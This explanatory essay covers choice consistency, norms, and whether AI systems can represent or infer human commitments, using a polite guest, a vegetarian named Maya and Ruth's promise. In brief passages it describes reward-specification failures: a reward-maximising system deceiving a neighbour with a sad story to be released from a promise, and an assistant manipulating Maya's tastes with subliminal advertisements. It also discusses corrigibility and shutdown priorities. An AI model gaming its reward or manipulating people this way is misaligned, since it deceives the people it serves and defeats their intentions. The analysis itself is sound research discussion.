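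Let T be nothing, this apple and another apple, and let S be nothing and this apple. The guest chooses this apple from T. It is still there in S, but she chooses nothing. (Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were choosing between lotteries, where manners don't come into it.)

No fixed utility function over "apple" and "nothing" can reproduce her choices. Taking nothing from the basket with one apple requires U(nothing) > U(apple), while taking an apple from the basket with two requires U(apple) > U(nothing). But nobody who knew her reason would call her irrational. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. If he is right, the observer claim has a problem even before anybody asks what the guest wants, because an observer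 with only the record of her choices couldn't tell good manners from confusion.

Other violations of contraction consistency don't involve norms. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) contrasts the guest with a diner from a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa. The diner can have steak or fish and orders fish. When the waiter adds that there are also frog's legs and fried snails, he switches to steak. He doesn't trust a mediocre restaurant to cook steak well, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

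A fixed utility function handles the diner well if it ranks what he ends up eating instead of the words on the menu. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, fish 6 and a bad steak 2. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that the steak will be good, ordering it is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so he orders fish. If seeing snails on the menu raises his estimate to 90%, ordering steak is worth 9.2, so he switches. The longer menu changed his information but not what he cares about. The guest, by contrast, learns nothing about the first apple from seeing a second one.

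### Calling it "the last apple"

The obvious fix is to describe the guest's options more fully. She can take the last apple, take an apple while another is left, or take nothing. Utilities of 0, 2 and 1, respectively, then fit both of her choices. This follows Hausman's proposal, since her total evaluation of taking the last apple includes the rudeness.

If modellers could redescribe options without limit, though, the theory would fit any behaviour, including that of the diner who kept paying to swap his lunch. They could make the whole menu part of each option's description, so that "an apple from a basket of two" and "an apple from a basket of three" are as different as an apple and a pear. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that violating a consistency condition would then be logically impossible. Such conditions compare how someone treats the same option on different menus, and under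 this description no option appears on more than one menu.

Suppose an observer watches a guest who is offered baskets of one, two and three apples and takes either one apple or none from each. There are eight possible patterns of behaviour.

| How the modeller describes the options | Patterns that some utility function fits |
| --- | --- |
| "Apple" or "nothing" | 2 of 8 |
| As above, but "last apple" is a separate option | 4 of 8 |
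| The whole basket is part of each option | 8 of 8 |

The first description allows only guests who always take an apple or never do, so it excludes the polite guest. The second allows her, but excludes a guest who takes an apple from a basket of two and refuses one from a basket of three. The third excludes nobody, so a modeller who used it would learn nothing from a guest's choice at one basket about what she will do at another.

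Bhattacharyya and colleagues work out a general version of the middle course. For each option, the modeller says which differences between menus don't matter to choosing it. For the polite guest, taking one of two apples is the same as taking one of three, but taking the only apple is different. The modeller then treats each group of equivalent cases as a single option and applies the usual axioms. The result is the ordinary theory if no differences between menus matter, and the empty one if they all do.

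But the modeller has to supply the grouping, because it can't come from the consistency conditions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept this, and say that removing the inconsistency from such examples through their reformulation doesn't weaken at all Sen's argument that we have to know a person's motives before we can call her choices unreasonable.

### Keeping the rule separate from the preference

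Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and write the norm down separately. Their norm is a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids anyone to choose from it. The guest's list has one entry:

(nothing or this apple; this apple)

She simply prefers an apple to nothing. The norm rules out some options, and she picks the one she likes best from the rest. If there is only one apple, she takes nothing, because the norm forbids taking it, but if there are two, she takes one.

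This is close to what Sen meant by following a rule that isn't one of your goals. The guest wants the last apple but doesn't take it, and the model represents both facts. Hausman's version represents only that she ranks taking the last apple below taking nothing. Both models predict the same choices, so we can't tell from her choices which is right.

The two representations do differ in how easily a system could use them in a new situation. Suppose the host says, "Do have it, we've all had one." If the system has stored the norm separately, along with the fact that a host can waive it, it deletes the entry and predicts that the guest will take the apple. If it has stored only a low utility for "last apple", it cannot work out how much of the low number came from manners and how much from a dislike of the apple itself. Similarly, if Ruth's neighbour releases her from her promise to help with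 the move, the system needs information about what she would like to do apart from the promise.

A list of forbidden pairs can be as empty as an unlimited redescription. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restriction on what the norm forbids, except that it must allow at least one option on every menu. If a modeller could write the list after seeing the choices, he could forbid everything the guest didn't take and explain any behaviour. The model has content only if the norm comes from a source other than those choices, such as a book of etiquette or the guest's own account.

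Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that the model also makes people too obedient, because nobody in it ever chooses a forbidden option. But a man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may well take the last mango on the tray, even though he would leave the last pear. They think conforming to norms is one consideration among many, which a strong enough liking can outweigh.

This seems true of table manners. It is less clearly true of promises, and some people would say it is false of their moral principles. An engineer who writes Maya's resolution into a utility or reward function has to decide whether anything can outweigh it.

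### A penalty, a strict priority or a constraint?

Suppose Maya lets the assistant choose one of four lunches. There is a small chance that a kitchen or courier will mix up the orders and send her meat. The scores below are invented, and the last column subtracts 10 points multiplied by the chance of getting meat.

| Lunch | Taste | Chance of meat | Taste minus expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
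| Plain rice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Curry from a vegetarian café | 7 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.99999 |
| Curry from a grill | 8 | 1 in 50 | 7.8 |
| Roast duck | 19 | Certain | 9 |

With a penalty of 10, the assistant orders the duck, which scores 12 points more than the café's curry on taste and so still leads by 2 after the penalty. The engineer has in effect let any taste advantage above 10 points override Maya's resolution.

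A higher penalty helps. With a penalty of 20, the assistant orders the grill's curry, and with a penalty of 100 it orders the café's. If taste scores have no upper limit, a better duck could still outweigh a penalty of 100. If they can't go above 20, no lunch that is certain to contain meat can outweigh a penalty of 21. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by the computational neuroscientist Aran Nayebi, uses this idea to design an AI system that accepts correction. Nayebi gives the system five scores. Those for deferring to people and keeping the off switch accessible rank above the score for doing its task, which has an upper limit. He sets the weights far enough apart that a gain on a lower-ranked score can't make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one.

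When the assistant is uncertain, it multiplies the penalty by the chance of meat. If taste scores run from 0 to 20 and the penalty is 2,000,000, no gain in taste can outweigh an extra risk greater than 1 in 100,000, but a large enough gain can outweigh a smaller risk. So a very large penalty contains a hidden risk threshold, equal to the range of taste scores divided by the penalty.

A strict priority has no such threshold. The assistant first compares each dish's chance of containing meat, and considers taste only when the chances are exactly equal. No dish can now be delicious enough to override Maya's resolution. But if the café's curry has a one-in-a-million chance of containing meat and the plain rice has none, the assistant orders the rice, even if it is burnt. In real kitchens the chance is never exactly zero, and two restaurants hardly ever have exactly the same chance. Tiny differences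 in risk would therefore decide nearly every choice, and Maya's tastes would almost never affect her lunch.

No ordinary utility function can represent a strict priority when the options include gambles. Under continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, if you prefer A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C, with a small enough chance of C, is better than B. Suppose A is a curry with no chance of meat, B is plain rice and C is the duck. Under a strict priority, a gamble with any chance of the duck is worse than the rice, which violates continuity. To represent Maya's ranking, a modeller needs a pair of numbers for each lunch and compares the second numbers only when the first ones tie, as in alphabetical order.

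Some researchers want AI systems to have priorities like this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which also models choices between incomparable options, argues that a system needs such priorities to do its job well and still let people switch it off. "Non-Archimedean" means that no number of small gains on one score can outweigh a loss on another. A strict priority is more plausible for an off switch than for lunch. Even there, the system would put the tiniest reduction in the chance of disobeying ahead of all its other goals, unless its designers set it to ignore chances below a certain size.

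With a constraint, engineers state that size openly. If the assistant must order the tastiest lunch with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing meat, it orders the café's curry, which is probably what Maya would want. If the limit were 1 in 20, it would order the grill's curry, and her resolution doesn't settle which limit is right. At just under 1 in 1,000 per lunch, she would have about a 22% chance of eating meat at least once in 250 working lunches. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a limit of about 1 in 25,000. A constraint also treats every risk below the limit as zero, and gives no guidance if every lunch on the menu is over it.

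Engineers who train AI systems often limit an average instead of each decision. In Safe RLHF, a method Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, one network scores a language model's answers for helpfulness and another scores them for harm. The engineers train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score below a limit. They do this by turning the limit back into a penalty, which rises while the average is over the limit and falls while it is under.

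Limiting an average can be a bad way to represent a resolution. Suppose the assistant has to keep meat to an average of 1 lunch in 1,000. If we ignore the café's tiny risk, it could order from the grill once every 20 lunches and exactly meet the limit, since 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000. Average taste would rise from 7 to 7.05. But Maya resolved not to eat meat, so the assistant shouldn't treat the limit as an allowance to use up.

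The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists a few things that Claude should never do, such as helping someone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and says that Claude shouldn't weigh these rules against other considerations. It sets the threshold for applying them in words. They apply mainly to flagrant cases, in which Claude knows that it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks this quite likely, and Claude is supposed to use its judgement in the rest. The rules limit what Claude itself does, and don't give it the goal of preventing such weapons everywhere. However, the constitution is an English text that engineers use in training, and a network trained on it might learn something more like a large penalty, which a tempting enough case could outweigh.

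### Yesterday's promise

Promises raise a further problem, because whether Ruth should help her neighbour on Saturday depends on something she said earlier in the week. Most work on reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward function, which calculates the reward from the present state and action alone. Suppose the state on Saturday records only that the sun is out and that the neighbour has boxes to move. A Markov reward function then has to give Ruth the same reward for going walking whether or not she promised to help, so it can't penalise her for breaking a promise without also penalising her for walking when she never made one.

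In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues asked whether a designer who knows which ways of behaving are acceptable can always find a Markov reward function that makes exactly those the best ones. They proved that this is not always possible, even in an environment with only two states and two actions.

A promise can have the same structure. Suppose Ruth's parents are divorced, and she has promised to spend Christmas with one of them and New Year with the other. Either order will do. Let m₁ and f₁ be the rewards for visiting her mother or her father at Christmas, and m₂ and f₂ the rewards for visiting them at New Year. Both ways of keeping the promise must earn more than both ways of breaking it, so in particular:

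- mother then father must beat mother twice: m₁ + f₂ > m₁ + m₂, so f₂ > m₂
- father then mother must beat father twice: f₁ + m₂ > f₁ + f₂, so m₂ > f₂

These can't both be true, because the right visit at New Year depends on where Ruth went at Christmas, which isn't an input to the reward function.

A designer can make any single course of action optimal by rewarding each step of it, so there would be no difficulty if she had promised to visit her mother first and her father second. The difficulty arises when a promise can be kept in more than one way, as most promises can.

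The designer can fix this by adding the missing fact to the state. If the state at New Year records where Ruth spent Christmas, the function can give 1 point for visiting the other parent and 0 for visiting the same one again. Abel and colleagues' result still holds, because it concerns environments whose states the designer can't change.

Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, do this systematically. A reward machine is a small diagram of conditions and the events that lead from one to another. It runs alongside the environment and keeps track of what the reward depends on. One for Ruth's promise to her neighbour could look like this:

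| Current condition | Event | Reward | Next condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing owed | Ruth promises to help | 0 | Help owed |
| Help owed | Ruth helps | 0 | Nothing owed |
| Help owed | The neighbour releases her | 0 | Nothing owed |
| Help owed | Saturday ends | −10 | Nothing owed |

Designers can also state Ruth's rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". The rule becomes roughly "always, if Ruth promises, then Saturday does not end until she helps or her neighbour releases her". Software can translate many such formulas into reward machines.

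The machine records the promise but doesn't make it binding, since a walk worth 12 points would still outweigh the penalty. A system that maximised this reward might also ring the neighbour with a sad story about Ruth's back, because being released from the promise scores as well as helping. Someone also has to decide which events count. If Ruth said "I'll try to come", a promise detector would have to classify that as a promise or not, and people would disagree about it too.

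An ordinary reward machine also has a fixed number of conditions, which limits its memory. With ten conditions, it can't keep an exact count of twenty favours that Ruth owes. In 2025, Giovanni Varricchione and colleagues proposed pushdown reward machines, which add a stack, a memory where items are added and removed only at the top. The machine could add an item whenever someone does Ruth a favour and remove one whenever she returns it, with no limit on the number of items. Because it can read only the top item, it is better suited to counting debts than to looking up which of forty friends lent her a ladder.

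Recording Ruth's whole history in the state would avoid all such limits, but then no state would ever come up twice, just as every basket was a different option for the guest. Any behaviour would maximise some reward function, and a system couldn't use how she treated one promise to predict how she'll treat the next. As with the apples, the designer has to say which parts of the past matter.

### Numbers for whole reward functions

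An engineer can, then, write down much of what Maya and Ruth are committed to by using a suitable description of the options, a threshold and some memory. The result is still one function that ranks lunches or Saturdays. Sen's higher-order ranking ranks orderings of lunches, so its counterpart in machine learning would rank whole reward functions.

Single numbers can't represent Maya's ranking of all six orderings, because she left some pairs unranked and numbers would rank or tie every pair. If her ranking were complete, each reward function could have a number, such as 3 for her principle, 2 for taste with sympathy and 1 for taste alone. But those numbers still wouldn't belong in any of the three functions, because each function scores lunches, not reward functions.

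An engineer could force the commitment into the function by making Maya's tastes part of the state, in the spirit of Jeffrey's preferences about preferences. The function might then give 5 points for every day on which she likes curry better than chicken. But this turns her opinion of her tastes into a target for the assistant, which would earn points for changing her tastes by any means that worked, including the subliminal advertisements she would be furious about.

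Many value-learning systems assign probabilities to whole reward functions. A system that has watched Maya order lunch might assign 80% to a reward function that favours meat and 20% to one that doesn't. These probabilities measure how likely each function is to explain her orders. Maya could agree with both probabilities and still think the 20% function is the better one to live by.

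## Can a system infer commitments from what people choose?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses Maya's orders to estimate how probable each of her possible reward functions is. Nobody has to ask her anything, which is much of the method's appeal. If it could also infer her resolution from her orders, an assistant could learn to respect people's commitments just by watching them.

### From 30 orders to a reward function

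Engineers start by listing the reward functions Maya might have. They then choose a behavioural model, which predicts what she would order if a given reward function were hers. The system uses the model to calculate how probable her actual orders are under each reward function. It then raises the probability of the reward functions under which her orders were likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

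Suppose Maya only ever chooses between meat and no meat. Then all that matters is the utility gap g, which is the utility of a meat lunch minus the utility of a meatless one. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the odds of her ordering meat are exp(g). She ordered meat 24 times and something else 6 times, so the gap that fits best is:

g = ln(24/6) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

A different β would change the size of the gap (2.77 with β = 0.5, 0.46 with β = 3) but not its sign. Thirty orders is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval, about 0.5 to 2.3, contains only positive gaps.

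The method can quickly become very confident. Suppose the engineers allow only two possibilities, a gap of 1.39 and a gap of −1, which means Maya ranks meat lower. With a gap of −1, she should order meat only 27% of the time, and her 30 orders are almost 100 million times less probable than with a gap of 1.39. A system that initially assigned a 99% probability to her ranking meat lower would end up putting the odds at about a million to one that she ranks it higher.

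The calculation is harder for a driver or a robot because their actions have later consequences. Turning left may bring no immediate reward but lead to a faster road. The system therefore has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function before it can predict a single turn.

### A habit that fits equally well

Now suppose that Maya does rank meat lower, with a gap of −1, but habit pulls her towards her usual order. If h is the strength of that pull on the same scale as g, the odds of her ordering meat are exp(g + h). With h = 2.39, the sum is 1.39, so the model predicts meat 80% of the time. It fits her orders exactly as well as the explanation from taste does, and so does any other pair of numbers with the same sum:

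| Utility gap (g) | Pull of habit (h) | Predicted share of meat orders | Maya's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | Prefers meat |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | Indifferent |
| −1 | 2.39 | 80% | Prefers no meat |
| −10 | 11.39 | 80% | Strongly prefers no meat |

More orders wouldn't help. If Maya ordered meat 2,400 times out of 3,000, the system could estimate the sum more precisely but still couldn't determine how much of it was habit. Its answer would depend on how probable the engineers thought each row was before they saw any orders. Engineers who leave habit out of the model are in effect setting h to zero, and the odds of a million to one depend on that assumption.

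Seeing Maya in other circumstances might help. Suppose she spends a month in another city, where she has no usual order, and chooses meat 27% of the time. If habit doesn't affect her choices there and her ranking is the same as at home, then the gap is −1. But the chicken in that city might be bad. The engineers could check this by sending her to a third city, but they would again have to assume that something had stayed the same.

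### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is much more general. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her habits, biases and mistakes. If π is her policy, meaning what she does in every situation, then:

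p(R) = π

In this setup, the observer knows the policy perfectly, so more data can't help. The observer has to work backwards from the policy π to the planner p and the reward function R. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. For example, Maya's only aim could be to eat as much plain rice as possible, if her planner is very bad at getting rice.

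Three pairs fit any behaviour at all:

| Planner | Reward function | What Maya would be like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produces her policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does and always fails |

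A system that assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out a large loss either. Whatever it does for Maya, she might have a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

These pairs are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that they can't be ruled out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists normally do with absurd explanations that fit the data.

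### Why simplicity doesn't rule out the absurd pairs

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. In any pair that fits Maya's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. The pair must therefore contain roughly all the information in the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table needs only the policy and a few more lines of code, so it is about as simple as a pair can be.

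The pair that gives a sensible account of Maya is probably more complex, because it has to separate what she wants from her mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these people has to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair on which people always want exactly what they do can leave out these details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is more complex but don't prove it, because nobody has formally defined a sensible account.

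They do prove a result that may be worse, which is that reversing the sign of the reward function in the correct pair leaves the behaviour the same if the planner reverses the sign back before using it. The program is only slightly longer, so simplicity can't distinguish what Maya wants from its opposite.

How complex something is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and one could invent a language in which the correct pair has a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Researchers haven't agreed on what makes a language reasonable, but someone would already have to know what Maya wants to invent a language that describes her wants unusually briefly.

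So the system needs a normative assumption, meaning one about which parts of a person's behaviour express what they want and which are mistakes. Behaviour alone can't establish it. Assuming that people want some things more than others, and often manage to get them, easily excludes the absurd pairs. But it doesn't settle Maya's case, because she is fairly sensible whether she orders meat from taste or from habit. To decide between the two, the engineers need a stronger assumption, such as that the orders she regrets are mistakes.

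The system observes even her regret only as behaviour. She may groan or type "I shouldn't have had that", but this is also consistent with a planner that makes her do so after every lunch she was glad to have eaten. What people say is evidence of what they want only if we assume that they usually mean it. That assumption seems safe, but the system can't learn it from the data.

The result counts against the observer claim that a vegetarian and a butcher would infer the same ranking from Maya's orders. Even with a perfect record, the vegetarian could treat the meat orders as lapses and the butcher could treat the meatless ones as lapses, without either overlooking any evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann call the result an instance of Hume's point that facts about what is don't by themselves establish what ought to be. This seems slightly too strong, because whether habit pulls Maya towards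 chicken is a question about her psychology, although whether to treat that pull as interference, but not her liking for the taste, is closer to a question about values.

### Don't people infer each other's wants all the time?

Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection themselves and answer that people can do it because they share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) are more optimistic in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assume that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, partly because most humans can. They add that machine learning already works well for other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples.

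Both views could be right, because labels contain the labellers' normative assumptions. If the labellers mark Maya's Tuesday wrap as a lapse, the system learns to apply their standard. This should work well where people agree. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Labellers might well disagree about Maya too.

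### Models with named biases

Engineers can also build particular mistakes into the behavioural model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. A larger k means more impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

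The people in their model walk around a small grid looking for lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Suppose that doughnuts are worth 10 to her when she eats them and −6 one step later, while the café's meal is worth 2 and then 8. With k = 1, her valuations change as she walks:

| | Doughnuts | Café |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without discounting | 4 | 10 |
| At the start, 4 steps from the doughnuts and 6 from the café | 1.0 | 1.3 |
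| At the door of the doughnut shop | 7.0 | 2.7 |

Economists would call Alice naive, because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning she does foresee it, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues' system infers a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness together. They gave it data on three of one person's lunches. The person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. A model that doesn't account for temptation would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the café lunch as noise. Their system gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people shown the same three lunches, 54% also thought the person prefers the café.

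So a system can conclude that someone prefers the option she chose less often, which is what an assistant would have to do for Maya. But the evidence that it does so correctly is weak. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. The experiment also had no real diner whose preferences anyone could check, so it tests only whether the system reasons as people do. Evans and colleagues accept that researchers need a better standard.

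The model also makes a normative assumption, that the undiscounted values are what the person really cares about and that impatience is a bias. Someone could argue instead that Alice sees the doughnuts clearly only when she is standing in front of them. Most people would probably agree with Evans and colleagues about their example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. Maya's case fits the model less well, because she gave up meat for the animals' sake and eating a chicken wrap may never make her feel worse. Engineers could add her appetite to the list of biases, but they would be assuming the answer they wanted the system to find.

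It might be possible to predict biases instead of listing them. People have limited time and memory, so they use shortcuts, and a theory of which shortcuts are worth using could predict their mistakes. For example, ordering the usual saves Maya from reading the menu, so we should expect habit to have some pull on her. Armstrong and Mindermann, who mention this approach briefly, think it would be extremely difficult in practice and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The theory would also have to predict the strength of each bias precisely. Maya's ranking reverses when the pull of habit passes 1.39, and we can't tell from the fact that habits save effort whether the pull is 0.5 or 2.39.

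### Looking inside Maya's head

Armstrong later proposed inferring preferences from a person's thoughts as well as her behaviour. When Maya thinks about ordering the wrap, she imagines the situation and labels some outcomes as better than others. Armstrong would infer her preferences from these labels. The earlier result doesn't rule this out, because two people can behave identically while labelling outcomes differently. Maya's opinions about her own tastes would also count, as labels in her mental model of herself, so the method could in principle find her higher-order ranking.

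It still needs the normative assumption that a person's preferences consist of these labels. That is fairly plausible, but neuroscientists can't yet read such models from a brain. If they could, they would have to decide which labels were Maya's own. When she imagines what her grandmother would say about lunch, she labels chicken soup excellent from her grandmother's point of view. Maya also labels the wrap both delicious and wrong, and finding both of these labels wouldn't settle which should determine what she eats.

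### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Engineers who get the behavioural model roughly right will still get some details wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) developed a way to study the consequences. They suppose that a person's behaviour comes from one model while the system assumes another, and ask whether the system still learns a reward function close enough to the real one. A wrong value of β is harmless because the system still ranks all policies in the right order, just as Maya's gap stayed positive for every β.

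Other errors can do much more damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. If the system is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, nobody can guarantee that the reward function it infers will be less than 0.5 from hers. The same is true if it is wrong about what her actions lead to.

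For example, suppose the system assumes that Maya discounts future reward, so that a point tomorrow is worth 0.90 of a point today to her. It then can't distinguish her real reward function from one that also gives her 9,000 points whenever she eats meat and takes away 10,000 the next day, because 9,000 − 0.90 × 10,000 = 0. But if a point tomorrow is actually worth 0.91 to her, the second function gives each meat lunch a net penalty of 100 points, which would outweigh everything else she cares about at lunchtime.

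Someone who orders meat 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who orders it 49.9% of the time, but the Boltzmann model gives them opposite rankings. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function has this weakness.

These are worst cases. Engineers could avoid the discounting problem by ruling out rewards of thousands of points for a lunch. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions, but warn that the remaining set must still contain the person's real reward function. If 50.1% means Maya is nearly indifferent, getting her ranking backwards would probably do her little harm, but their scale doesn't measure how much she cares. Leaving out a habit worries me more than either problem, since it reversed Maya's ranking even with ordinary numbers.

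 They also leave open whether hyperbolic discounting, which Evans and colleagues used, is as fragile as the ordinary kind.

### Watching someone who is still learning

Maya may still be finding out which vegetarian dishes she likes, so her early orders may be a poor guide to her preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about someone in this position. Their example is a film viewer who tries several genres before deciding that she likes thrillers. The observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

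They consider two kinds of learner. The first, a no-regret learner, can make any mistakes at first, as long as her average shortfall from the best option (her "regret") eventually shrinks to zero. The observer can identify her best option well enough by assuming it is whatever she chose last. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss is at most one point more than the upper limit on the learner's total loss.

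But the observer can't recover the rest of her ranking. Someone who always orders lentil curry might love it and dislike everything else, or she might be equally happy with any lunch. Both explanations fit her orders, and watching her for longer won't show which is right.

A Boltzmann learner gradually discovers how much she likes each option, and at each stage she is more likely to choose the options that currently seem better to her. Her less favoured choices show how she ranks the alternatives. The observer can convert the frequency of each choice into a reward, as in the calculation that gave 1.39 for Maya. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the total error. If she learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option now and then, the average error shrinks towards zero. They conjecture a similar guarantee for predicting how often she will choose each option, but haven't proved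 it.

Both models assume that the learner ends up mostly choosing what she prefers. If Maya still ordered meat 80% of the time after a year, an observer using either model would conclude that she prefers it, however often she meant to stop. If she instead kept her resolution and never ate meat, the guarantee for Boltzmann learners would not apply, because it holds only after the learner has tried every option at least once.

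### Paying to lose an option

Some behaviour is harder to explain by taste alone. Suppose Maya pays extra for a delivery app that lists only vegetarian restaurants. If she prefers meat by 1.39 and habit doesn't affect her orders, access to meat is worth about 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 to her per lunch, so she is paying to make her lunches worse. If she ranks meat lower by 1 and habit makes her order it 80% of the time, access to meat makes her lunches worse by an average of 0.8, so she has a reason to pay to remove it. Her purchase helps to distinguish these two explanations, which her 30 orders could not do. Beth's longer walk to the café is similar evidence.

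Maya could have other reasons for the purchase, such as better curry. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a detour like Beth's, some suggested that the diner had been heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. Even if Maya is paying to avoid temptation, her purchase doesn't reveal why she wants to avoid it. A smoker who throws away his cigarettes for his health is also avoiding temptation, but he has no commitment in Sen's sense.

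People also go out of their way to prevent a lapse only if they foresee it. Alice wouldn't take a detour to avoid the doughnut shop, because she doesn't expect to go in. Beth's foresight can even hide what she prefers. If there were no detour, she might go straight to the nearest doughnut shop, knowing that she would never get past the other one, and her choices would look like those of someone who just likes doughnuts.

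### Refusing at any price

A person with a commitment may refuse to break it at any price. Suppose a customer's utility gap for meat is −3, so that she orders it about 5% of the time, and each £1 off raises the gap by 0.5. At £10 off, the gap is 2 and she should order meat 88% of the time. Under this model, the probability that she refuses five such offers in a row is about 1 in 40,000, so if she does, she probably isn't trading meat off against money in this way.

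Maya could be refusing meat on principle, because of an allergy, or because she finds it disgusting. An assistant also can't tell from her refusals whether she has a rule that nothing outweighs or just attaches a very large penalty to eating meat, because she might have accepted £50. It could find out by offering her bigger and bigger discounts on chicken, but someone who had asked for help giving up meat would have good reason to object.

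Engineers can also look for rules in demonstrations. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published a method in 2020 in which the system starts with a known reward function and predicts what people would do if nothing were forbidden. It then looks for things it predicted people would often do but that they never did. Suppose the shortest route to a building crosses a lawn, and the system expects 60% of couriers to take it. If ten couriers all walk round, their routes are (1/0.4)¹⁰, or about 9,500, times more probable with a rule against crossing the lawn than without one.

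This works for rules that people keep. A strict rule against meat would give Maya's 24 meat orders a probability of zero, so the system would reject that rule. The system would have to allow for lapses, and would again have to work out which orders were lapses.

The method also depends on knowing what people would otherwise want. An observer who knows that the dinner guest likes apples can infer that something stopped her from taking the last one. Without that knowledge, the observer would need to see her take an apple from a fuller basket. Even then, several rules fit what she did. She might leave the last apple whenever she is a guest, or only when somebody else hasn't had one.

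### What a whole group's choices can reveal

Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, argues that a single person's choices cannot reveal higher-order preferences in the way that Samuelson thought purchases could reveal ordinary ones. Someone who gives to charity might be acting on a moral principle, or might want to secure other people's loyalty or relieve her own discomfort at the sight of poverty. Silva-Leander treats principle and self-interest as equally probable explanations when there is no further information.

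He thinks that groups are different. People's interests vary, whereas he defines meta-preferences as ones that members of a group share when they look beyond their own interests. The more people agree on something, the less likely it is that it happens to suit them all. His axiom of revealed meta-preferences therefore makes the probability that a meta-preference lies behind a consensus depend on n, the number of people who reach it:

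p(meta-preference | consensus) = f(n), where f never falls as n rises

Suppose 20 colleagues all vote for a meatless canteen, and each vote has an 80% chance of serving the voter's own interests. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 votes do so is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. On Silva-Leander's assumptions, there is then about a 99% chance that the colleagues share a principle that favours the meatless canteen.

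To use the axiom, a system needs records of what groups agreed on, not just what individuals bought. Silva-Leander also has to assume that nobody coerced or deceived anyone, and that everyone had equal influence and enough information. He accepts that these conditions may never hold. It is also doubtful that the voters' interests are independent. If the meatless canteen is cheaper, the vote might suit all 20 colleagues for the same reason. A group can also share a prejudice, as when a village votes unanimously to keep outsiders away.

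None of this would help an assistant that serves only Maya, because a principle only she holds isn't a meta-preference by Silva-Leander's definition. His meta-preferences also rank options rather than orderings, so even a perfect consensus about canteens couldn't show that Maya thinks it better to be moved by sympathy than by taste alone.

### Which commitments leave traces?

A commitment is easiest to detect when it makes someone act differently from how she otherwise would. If Ruth goes walking every sunny Saturday except the one on which she promised to help her neighbour, the exception is good evidence that the promise mattered, provided that the system knows about the promise. Maya's lapses might leave a weaker trace. If she usually picks the curry when she orders at nine in the morning and the wrap when she orders at half past twelve, she may be trying to keep a resolution that she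 finds hard to keep when she is hungry. Each trace has other possible explanations:

| Commitment | Possible trace | Another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's promise | She carries boxes on a sunny Saturday | She enjoys her neighbour's company |
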